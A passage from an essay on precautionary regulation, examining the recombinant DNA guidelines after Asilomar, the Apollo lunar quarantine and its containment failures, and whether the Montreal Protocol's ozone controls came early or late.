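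Several members of Congress wanted something similar for the whole country. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed making the guidelines compulsory, with fines of up to $50,000 and possible imprisonment. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, none of which passed. Berg and other leading biologists lobbied hard against such controls, and Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. By then the feared accidents had not happened, and Congress was losing interest.

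### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

Much of the new evidence was about K-12. The original strain came from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it was poorly suited to life in the gut and usually passed through without settling there. Added genes were likely to slow its growth further. The NIH calculated in 1976 that if a new strain made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural competitor, it would fall to one part in a million in about 200 generations. For bacteria that divide every hour, that is a little over a week. Some added genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, could instead help a bacterium survive.

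Some of this evidence was available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague reported that K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the evidence. In 1977 scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could accidentally become a dangerous gut pathogen. Berg counted more than 250 recombinant DNA studies by February 1978, with no sign of harm. Scientists had done much of that work under the disputed precautions, so the absence of harm was only limited evidence that the precautions were unnecessary.

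NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also led an NIH-sponsored experiment that tested the original fear directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. The team put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to animals, and checked whether the animals became infected or developed tumours. In 1979 the NIH announced that the results showed this kind of research was safe.

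A companion study from the same group, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested viral DNA without bacteria. It found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. Animals that ate the DNA did not become infected, which was reassuring because people had worried most about infection through swallowing.

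Susan Wright, a historian of science, later found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the test. According to a column about her findings in the environmental magazine Grist, they considered testing the worst case, using bacteria likely to thrive in the animals, but chose a weakened strain, partly because an alarming result might bring more regulation. One of them called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the column, some of the animals developed tumours anyway, and the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication is at least partly wrong, since the team published some of its findings in *Science*.

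The criticism of the design is harder to dismiss. Testing a weakened strain was a poor basis for letting people use stronger ones, though it made sense as a check on the existing rules, which required weakened bacteria for experiments like this one. The results were also published too late to explain why the NIH first loosened the guidelines, especially for *E. coli*, at the end of 1978. In January 1980, the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

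### Foresight or self-interest?

On a favourable reading, this is how an early rule should work. The scientists who understood the technique best raised the alarm, stopped, and agreed on precautions that were strict because they knew so little about the risks. They planned from the start to revise these precautions. The guidelines required a review at least once a year, and the NIH relaxed them substantially within three years. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgment of Asilomar must rest on what people knew in 1975 and ignore both the later absence of accidents and the benefits of the research.

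Critics think the scientists were mainly trying to keep control. Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is an early version of this view, and Wright's *Molecular Politics* describes a struggle among interest groups over who would govern the technology. The Asilomar organisers explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the conference. Members of the activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the panel, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

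These arguments resurfaced in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron recalled that the participants in 1975 had mostly been excited about doing the work. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that they accepted restrictions because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. He adds that most of them did not know that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme, or that Stanford and the University of California had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Berg learned about the patent application a few weeks before the conference and was horrified. If it had become public, the scientists' restraint would have looked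 like a way to protect a business.

The critics are right about Asilomar but somewhat less right about the guidelines. Before issuing them, Fredrickson held a public meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The US arms control agency had also confirmed in 1975 that the new Biological Weapons Convention prohibited making weapons with recombinant DNA, though the ban did not stop the Soviet programme. A more lasting weakness was that the NIH was both the main funder and the regulator of this research, much as the AEC had been for nuclear power.

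The precautions were real even if they were self-interested, and fear of outside control may well be why biologists acted so early. Leaving out the hardest subjects also made it easier to agree. The 2025 meeting had a much broader agenda and included activists, social scientists and Indigenous representatives. It produced 27 statements, each needing support from only about 30 people. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thinks it was reasonable to leave the safety question to experts in 1975, when very few people could do the work. He no longer thinks researchers should decide alone, and he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like the first now that the tools are cheap and widely available.

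## Would the Apollo quarantine have contained lunar microbes?

A decade before Asilomar, some biologists worried that astronauts might bring dangerous new microbes back from the Moon, a risk they called back contamination. To prevent it, NASA built a special laboratory and planned a three-week quarantine. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, but the case is still useful because the records show fairly clearly how well these precautions would have worked against a real danger.

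### A small chance of something terrible

Most scientists thought the Moon's surface was sterile. It has no air or liquid water, ultraviolet light and particles from the Sun bombard it, and its temperature swings between extremes. William Compton's NASA history, reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, quotes the NASA geologist Elbert King: "If you really wanted to try to design a sterile surface, this was it."

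But nobody had a sample to check. In the early 1950s chemists had made amino acids, building blocks of life, from simple ingredients, and they later reported a related molecule in meteorites, suggesting that life might be common in space. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought microbes could survive a little way below the Moon's surface. In July 1964 a conference of the Space Science Board, which advised NASA on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, concluded that no one could rationally rule out lunar life. It added that a failure to find life would not prove there was none, and a reader at NASA's Houston centre pencilled "Like witches" next to that sentence.

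The conference was more persuasive about the stakes. Sagan had compared a lunar outbreak to the measles that killed many people in Polynesia. The 1964 report also described an organism that could overgrow life on Earth without making anyone ill, as crabgrass takes over a lawn. In March 1966 George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, told Congress that the chance of bringing back deadly material was one in a hundred million. Later that year he lowered the estimate to one in a billion. Both figures were expert guesses, like the AEC's estimate of one in a million for a reactor disaster.

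### How NASA came to accept a quarantine

Joshua Lederberg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for his work on bacterial genetics, did much to get biologists a hearing. Ray traces his interest to a 1957 conversation about whether the Soviet Union might explode a nuclear weapon on the Moon, which would have ruined any evidence there about the origin of life. Lederberg lobbied the Academy, which set up the Space Science Board in 1958. At first the board's members worried mainly about forward contamination, in which spacecraft carry Earth's microbes to other worlds. In February 1960 the board also recommended precautions for anything returning to Earth. A report from its 1962 summer study warned of "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind", and the *Washington Post* covered it that August.

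NASA took little notice, partly because nobody senior there advocated for biology. In February 1964, engineers in Houston proposed a room about ten feet square for opening boxes of Moon rocks. Its only purpose was to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth.

The Public Health Service already had the legal power to keep communicable diseases out of the United States. In September 1965 one of its senior officials, James Goddard, asked NASA staff whether they were certain that nothing could live anywhere on the Moon, and they were not. NASA then asked whether immigration officers would admit the Apollo crews if it handled them like earlier astronauts, and was told they would not. Laws written for ordinary diseases thus gave Goddard's agency a means of control over the whole Moon programme. By October this pressure had turned the plan for a small room into a design for an 86,000-square-foot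 Lunar Receiving Laboratory. Congress gave $8.1 million for its construction in 1966, a tiny part of Apollo's budget. The main objection was that NASA would be putting up another expensive building in Texas.

NASA won back some of the power it had lost. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, with members from NASA, the Academy and the health, agriculture and interior departments, began work in 1966. According to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter 2001), the regulatory agencies had the word "advisory" removed from its name. But in August 1967 the regulatory agencies agreed to take no action affecting the lunar programme without the unanimous recommendation of the agencies on the committee, which gave NASA, as a member, a veto. NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless the safety of the mission required it.

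Public fear had little to do with these decisions. Carter finds that few people outside government paid attention until magazines began covering the subject in late 1968. *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly microbe from space, reached the bestseller lists in 1969, after the laboratory had been built. Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory".

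### The quarantine step by step

The final plan for Apollo 11 went like this:

1. **The return flight.** The two astronauts who had walked on the Moon would brush and vacuum dust off their suits before rejoining the third. They would keep the air pressure higher in the command module, the capsule that would take them home, so that air flowed away from it. During the trip back, canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide would also filter particles out of the air.
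2. **Splashdown.** A swimmer would open the hatch in the Pacific and pass in biological isolation garments, zipped coveralls with filtered masks. Once the crew had climbed into a raft, the swimmers would disinfect them and the hatch. A helicopter would then carry the crew to the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*.
3. **The trailer.** On board, the astronauts would enter a sealed, converted Airstream travel trailer with a doctor and a technician. The trailer would travel by ship to Hawaii, by aircraft to Houston and by truck to the laboratory.
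4. **The laboratory.** The crew would live behind a biological barrier. Technicians would handle the samples through gloves built into sealed cabinets, one of which held a vacuum.
5. **The tests.** Biologists would look for microbes under the microscope, try to grow them in cultures, and expose plants and animals to lunar material. The animals included mice, fish, clams and shrimp.
6. **Release.** The crew could leave 21 days after their first exposure if they stayed healthy and the early tests found nothing. The samples would stay for 50 to 80 days. Any doubtful result could keep either of them inside for longer.

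Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, in *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, say the tests aimed to find agents that might infect or poison people, animals or plants. An earlier version would have searched for life of any kind. Wolf Vishniac, the Academy's representative on the committee, pointed out that this would use up a lot of rock and that the crew might bring back only a little. He thought any alien organisms were bound to reach Earth eventually if exploration continued, so the biologists should look only for dangerous ones. Even the reduced programme needed 1.2 kilograms of lunar material, about 5% of the expected haul, and geologists resented losing it.

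NASA gave itself the legal authority to enforce the quarantine in *Extraterrestrial Exposure* (1969), a regulation published on 16 July, the day Apollo 11 took off. Anyone who had touched the Moon was "extraterrestrially exposed", and so was anyone who touched that person, and anyone who touched the second person in turn. NASA's administrator could detain such people on probable cause, without a hearing, though they would have a chance to telephone a lawyer. Armed guards would secure the site. NASA employees could not let anyone out, even on a court's order, unless the administrator and NASA's chief lawyer approved. Breaking the rules could mean a year in prison or a $5,000 fine.

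The quarantine was certainly an early rule. The public warning came in 1962, the agreement with the committee in 1967 and the regulation in 1969, all before anyone had brought anything back from the Moon. The quarantine first constrained the astronauts when they splashed down on 24 July 1969.

### Where it leaked

In "One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?" (*Isis*, 2023), the Georgetown University historian Dagomar Degroot used archival records to study the quarantine. He concluded that any lunar microbes would probably have infected the astronauts, reached the Pacific and escaped from the laboratory.

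The first problem was dust, which covered the inside of the lunar module after the moonwalk. Both astronauts slept in their helmets and gloves because it irritated their skin and lungs. "Removing all the dust was clearly impossible," Degroot writes, as quoted in *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* (Felton, 2023). Any pathogen in the dust would easily have infected them.

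The capsule vented air into the atmosphere on its way down. The committee noticed this in 1968, but NASA found that a filter would weigh an unacceptable 30 pounds, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*.

Opening the hatch at sea was the most serious breach. The committee had wanted the *Hornet* to lift the capsule aboard still sealed, but in 1966 NASA learned that no American carrier had a crane rated to lift it in rough seas with the crew inside. The committee asked instead for a filter on the vent that would supply the floating capsule with fresh air. NASA replied that the cabin would become dangerously hot and stuffy within about ten minutes. The astronauts therefore put on their garments only after a swimmer had opened the hatch. The problem was public eight days before launch, when The Press (1969), a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted a *New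 York Times* article that called the astronauts' unfiltered breath probably the weakest link in the programme. The garments may not have helped much, since the crew found seawater inside them.

The laboratory had its own failures. On 25 July a photo technician picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found his hand covered in black dust. On 1 August a glove on the vacuum cabinet burst and exposed two technicians. Four days later an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with steam, leaked and exposed four more.

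Accounts differ on how many people these failures affected. In his history on Apollo Explorer, Compton counts the six technicians who had to join the quarantine after the burst glove and the leaking autoclave. Degroot, in a *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald, gives a total of 24 exposed workers. The counts may differ partly because some people, like the photo technician, were already in quarantine when they were exposed. Degroot also says NASA largely hid the failures from the public. That is true of some of them, but while the astronauts were still in quarantine, Time's *Terrestrial Troubles* reported ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and the exposure of the four technicians.

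### What NASA knew before launch

Degroot reports that officials had known about many of these faults for months. The autoclaves had failed in tests for almost a year. In December 1968 an inspection found 140 deficiencies in the laboratory. In a month-long rehearsal the following March, none of the individual laboratories finished its work without a break in containment.

David Sencer, the committee's chairman, protested to NASA's administrator on 7 April that opening the capsule at sea "violates the concept of containment". He also listed 22 changes the laboratory needed before the committee could certify it. But he accepted the recovery plan for the first mission, provided the crew kept the capsule as clean as possible. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. Vishniac complained that Apollo was moving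 too fast for the committee to stop.

In late May a team inspected the laboratory again and reported what still needed fixing. The person in charge of each area then signed a certificate of readiness, the last of them less than a day before splashdown, but nobody went back to check that NASA had made the fixes. An engineer had suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, a disease that keeps people in bed for several days. NASA objected and the committee advised against it, since a leak could have made much of Houston ill. That was sensible, but as a result nobody ever tested whether the laboratory could contain a live pathogen.

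The plan itself also allowed the quarantine to be broken. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel, 2017) lists among the plan's guiding assumptions that "the preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine". If an astronaut became too ill for the laboratory's doctors to treat, NASA would have moved him out, so a severe lunar infection was one of the things most likely to end the quarantine.

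The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) concluded that lethal lunar microbes would have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. Degroot later called the quarantine a failure too, and gave a much fuller account of what officials knew and how far they overstated their ability to protect the public. Carter is kinder and writes that the laboratory "functioned well", but he also thinks it is debatable whether it could have contained a deadly organism.

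### Is a leaky quarantine better than none?

Degroot concludes, "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." One reply is that an imperfect barrier can still be useful. The scientists at the 1964 conference expected containment to fail eventually. They wanted to slow the microbes down until someone could develop a countermeasure, and a few burst gloves matter less by that standard.

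Whether the reply works depends on the organism. If it could multiply in seawater, a single release might be enough, and the laboratory could do little after the hatch had opened. To use invented numbers, suppose such an organism had a 90% chance of escaping at splashdown and, independently, a 50% chance of escaping from the laboratory. Its overall chance of escape would be 1 − (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%. Cutting the laboratory's leak rate to 1% would lower that only to 1 − (0.1 × 0.99), or about 90%. Sencer and Vishniac likewise argued in 1969 that the open hatch made the rest of the quarantine useless.

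The quarantine would have done better against a disease that passed only between people in close contact. Doctors watched the astronauts for three weeks, and very few people came near them without protection. An illness that appeared in that time and stayed mild enough to treat in the laboratory might well have been contained there. Degroot's conclusion is right for the worst case the scientists had described, an organism that spreads through the environment, but it is probably too strong for some human diseases.

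Weak points in a barrier can also make people careless about the rest of it. The National Research Council found that many scientists and technicians thought lunar germs very unlikely and knew about the gap at splashdown, so they saw little reason to put up with the inconvenience of quarantine in Houston. Many breaches went unreported. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 people into isolation, and some others who were exposed fled before the guards arrived.

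In early 1970, after two missions had found no sign of life, NASA's committee was ready to stop isolating crews. The Space Science Board disagreed, and the quarantine continued through Apollo 14 in 1971. Pugel calculates that NASA brought back a quarter of all the Apollo samples under quarantine.

### Planetary protection after Apollo

The rules that grew out of these worries are called planetary protection. Their legal basis is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and harmful changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, supplies the details missing from the article through guidelines that space agencies generally follow but that are not legally binding.

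COSPAR sorts missions into five categories. Category I missions need no precautions. Category II, which has included the Moon since 2008, requires little more than documentation. Categories III and IV cover flights past, around or onto places that might support life, such as Mars. Category V covers anything that returns to Earth. Samples from a lifeless body such as the Moon are classed as an unrestricted Earth return and need no quarantine. Mars samples are a restricted Earth return, so they have to stay contained until scientists have sterilised them or shown that they are safe.

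In the United States, such a mission also needs White House approval. A 1977 presidential directive covers experiments that might have major effects on the environment, even if the agency is sure that such fears are unfounded. It replaced a similar order that President Kennedy issued in 1963.

Mars is more likely than the Moon to have microbes, but a robotic mission avoids Apollo's hardest problem because engineers can keep the capsule sealed when there is no crew inside to overheat or drown. The National Research Council recommended a simple laboratory, far more time to prepare it, and a management structure in which mission planners could not overrule planetary protection for convenience.

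In 2023 NASA expected to bring Martian samples home in the 2030s. But in January 2026 Congress declined to keep funding the existing programme, leaving no mission to fetch the samples that NASA's Perseverance rover had already collected. China has announced plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and return samples by about 2031. The first restricted return since Apollo may therefore be Chinese, and none of the American rules would apply to it.

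Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, a McGill University biologist who studies invasive species, think no laboratory on Earth would be safe enough. Their paper in the journal *Ambio*, summarised in *Protecting Earth From Extraterrestrial Contamination* (Cowing, June 2026), proposes a containment laboratory on the Moon. Robots would do all the work, and nothing would leave until tests had confirmed that it was sterile. They consider the probability of an alien outbreak "largely unknowable", according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*, and base their argument on the damage that invasive species have done on Earth. In 1981 a NASA-sponsored group had already designed such a laboratory for Earth orbit.

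Scientific American's *Should the Moon Be Quarantined?* gives the usual objections to a laboratory off Earth. It would be very expensive and could not hold the large instruments scientists need to get the most out of a sample. Andy Spry, a planetary protection consultant for NASA, prefers a high-security laboratory on Earth.

A laboratory on the Moon would remove the risk of a leak during landing on Earth. But the equipment that failed in Houston was mostly gloves, seals and autoclaves, which people were on hand to repair. A robotic laboratory would have nobody there to make repairs. It would also be of limited use once people start travelling to Mars, because astronauts can't be sterilised.

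## Were the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals early or late?

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, is probably the most famous example of governments acting before a disaster. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called it "preventive action on a global scale" in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to a Senate committee. But governments signed it more than two years after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They also introduced the controls in stages, some much earlier than others.

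### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, have low toxicity and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators, in place of dangerous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and later in spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and about 90% of it lies more than six miles up, mostly in the stratosphere. There it absorbs the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can damage DNA and cause cancer.

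CFCs destroy ozone in four steps:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down and rain does not wash it out, so air currents slowly carry it up to the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

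Steps 3 and 4 together turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom then returns to step 3, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. The two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, have atmospheric lifetimes of about 52 and 102 years, so they keep supplying chlorine and harming the ozone layer for decades after factories stop making them.

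In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying the effects of rocket exhaust, described how chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in *Nature* that CFCs would supply that chlorine.

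This warning described a much slower disaster than the ones Edward Teller's committee had imagined for reactors. According to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021), scientists at the time expected noticeable ozone loss only in the middle of the 21st century, even if emissions continued. Many scientists and businesses attacked the theory. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize for it 21 years after the warning.

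### The aerosol ban

At a meeting of the American Chemical Society later in 1974, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray. These were a sensible first target because cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers could use other propellants.

Some consumers began to boycott aerosol sprays. In September 1976 Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality and had worked for the CFC maker DuPont for 26 years, called for immediate regulation. "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty," he said. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, with exceptions for essential uses such as medical products. Canada and a few Nordic countries also phased them out.

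Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, so governments made these rules on theory alone. Benedick says the spring ozone losses over Antarctica began to worsen rapidly in 1979. If he is right, the American aerosol ban only narrowly counts as early.

The aerosol ban also did not cover refrigeration, foam or solvents, and most other countries did nothing. Over the next decade, growth in other uses cancelled out the reduction from aerosols.

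### From Vienna to Montreal

An international agreement took much longer. The UN Environment Programme began organising work on the ozone layer in 1975, but governments did not adopt the Vienna Convention until March 1985. The convention set up a framework for later agreements and committed governments to cooperate on research, but it did not limit any chemical.

Benedick blames the European Community for leading the opposition to controls. He says its position rested largely on data from a few big companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. American negotiators came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. Benedick negotiated for the United States, so his account may be unfair to the Europeans, but it fits the lack of limits in the Vienna Convention.

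The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, set limits on five CFCs and three halons, which are related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Countries then tightened its timetable twice within about five years.

| Agreed | Measure | What it required for CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | American aerosol ban | None in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | No limits |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998 |
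| June 1990 | London revisions | A full phase-out by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | A full phase-out by 1996 |

These dates are for industrialised countries. The original protocol gave developing countries ten more years. It came into force in January 1989, and its first limit, the freeze, began that July, nearly two years after the signing.

The treaty's designers expected to revise it, so they set up panels of scientists and engineers to report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on what industry could do about it. The makers of the recombinant DNA guidelines had also planned for revision, and biologists relaxed those rules after learning that their fears had been exaggerated. Ozone scientists, by contrast, found that they had been too optimistic.

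### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published balloon and ground measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone levels there in September and October, the early southern spring, were about 40% lower than in the 1960s, though they recovered later each spring. The scientists had hesitated to publish because the results seemed too fantastic.

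Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted this because it did not account for clouds that form in the stratosphere in extreme cold. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps frigid air over the continent, allowing these clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from compounds in which it had been harmless. When sunlight returns in spring, this chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

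The loss also began suddenly. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2, without any visible effect on ozone. The spring collapse began above that level, and someone monitoring only ozone would have had no warning of it.

Scientists tied the ozone hole to CFCs just too late to influence the treaty. While diplomats in Montreal were negotiating the final compromises, an international expedition was measuring the air over Antarctica with balloons, satellites and aircraft. About two weeks after the signing, its scientists announced preliminary results showing high levels of chlorine and the worst spring ozone loss so far.

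In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a reanalysis of all the earlier measurements. The panel concluded that CFCs and halons had caused the hole, and found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by a small but significant amount between 1969 and 1986. The damage was therefore under way both at the South Pole and beyond it before anyone signed the treaty.

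### Did the hole move the negotiators?

Benedick told the Senate that in 1987 the case for controls still rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. There was no evidence that more ultraviolet-B was reaching the ground, and the few existing measurements showed less. Most scientists treated the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

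Others think the hole mattered more. Willi and colleagues, for example, list it with a growing scientific consensus among the reasons countries signed. The order of events supports this view. Governments would not accept any limits in March 1985, learned of the hole in May, and by September 1987 had agreed to halve CFC use. In Birkland's terms, the hole was a potential focusing event because its sudden discovery revealed a possible harm, though few people lived beneath it.

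These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick is a good source on what the negotiators could prove, since he had every reason to follow the science closely. But an unexplained hole in the ozone layer can frighten a government without proving anything, and Benedick himself calls it "alarming". He may also have understated its influence, because the treaty was his greatest achievement and looks more impressive if it was pure foresight.

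The ozone hole probably made an agreement easier to reach, though it is harder to say what governments would have signed without it. The aerosol bans show that a few countries were willing to restrict CFCs on theory alone, but only in their least essential uses. The full phase-out more clearly followed the evidence, because governments agreed to it in 1990, after scientists had established both the damage and its cause.

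### A world without the treaty

Scientists estimate what the treaty prevented by modeling a world without it. In the best-known attempt, from 2009, NASA atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues assumed that ozone-depleting substances would keep increasing by 3% a year and simulated the atmosphere up to 2065. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

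The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that full implementation of the treaty would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths and more than 45 million cases of cataracts among Americans.

The chemistry behind these models is solid, but as Willi and colleagues point out, the models assume that nobody acts even as the ozone layer keeps thinning. Governments would surely have done something long before two-thirds of it was gone. A fairer comparison might be with a treaty signed ten or fifteen years later, which would have left much more chlorine in the air but probably not led to the ozone layer's collapse. The published figures are therefore a better guide to the size of the danger than to the number of lives saved by signing in 1987.

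### A world that acted in 1975

Willi and colleagues asked the opposite question: what would have happened if governments had acted on the 1974 warning straight away? They tried to include only measures that were feasible at the time. In their scenario, starting in 1975:

- aerosol makers everywhere cut their use of CFCs by 97%
- makers of insulating foam halve theirs
- better servicing of equipment and recycling cut the remaining production of the main CFCs by a quarter
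- from 1980, a less harmful chemical already on the market replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 used as a refrigerant
- developing countries, which used less than 5% of the total, make the changes at the same time as everyone else.

Remaining CFC use continues until the Montreal Protocol ends it on its actual timetable. Emissions of other ozone-depleting chemicals, such as halons, do not change.

The study did not simulate ozone directly. It used a standard proxy called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), which adds up the ozone-destroying power of all the relevant gases:

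EESC = Σ f × x × (Cl + α × Br)

For each gas, x is its concentration, f is the fraction that has broken down in that part of the stratosphere, Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in a molecule, and α is how many times more destructive a bromine atom is than a chlorine atom. If a gas has three chlorine atoms and no bromine, its concentration is 200 parts per trillion, and half of it has broken down, it contributes 0.5 × 200 × 3 = 300 parts per trillion. An ozone hole becomes noticeable over Antarctica when the total for all the gases reaches about 2,000 parts per trillion.

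| Effect of acting in 1975 | Mid-latitudes | Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Peak EESC | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Year in which the real world had already reached that level | 1987 | About 1985 |
| Recovery | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

The ozone hole would still have formed, but smaller and shallower. Actual chlorine levels over Antarctica have been above this scenario's peak for three decades. Global ozone loss would have stayed well below the actual worst of roughly 5%. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the cuts would have avoided emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2000, about 16% of all the carbon dioxide people emitted over that period.

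Some of the study's assumptions are generous. Several of the substitutes and recycling methods it cites as evidence of feasibility appeared only between 1988 and 1990, after the treaty had given companies a reason to develop them. The scenario also requires every government to agree within a year of a disputed paper, even though the European Community was still resisting more than a decade later. But it leaves out cuts to other chemicals, which would have helped further.

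The study concludes that the 1974 warning already came too late to prevent the hole. That is true of this set of cuts, but a complete and immediate stop might have done better. Even so, there was very little margin, since Benedick puts the chlorine level in the early 1970s at around two parts per billion, roughly the level at which Antarctic ozone began to collapse. Collingridge's dilemma was unusually severe here, because the chemicals had nearly reached a dangerous level before anyone suspected them.

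### When the ozone layer will recover

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere is responding slowly. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole.

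WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. The core report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

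The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of this trend because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. Newman estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. NOAA (2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

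Recovery may take longer than the 2022 assessment expected, partly because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions from this use, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

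### Damage to the sky and damage to people

If the harm is damage to the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol was late. By the time governments signed it, the ozone hole had been growing for years and ozone was already thinning over Europe and North America. Only the aerosol bans of the late 1970s arguably came before the damage.

If the harm is injury to people, the treaty has a much better claim to being early. In 1987 nobody had shown that ozone loss had hurt anyone, or even that more ultraviolet light was reaching the places where most people live. Doctors already knew that ultraviolet light from the sun causes skin cancer, but the large increase in ultraviolet light that scientists feared had not happened and still hasn't. Preventing injury to people was also part of the treaty's stated purpose, which is to protect human health and the environment from the effects of changes to the ozone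 layer.

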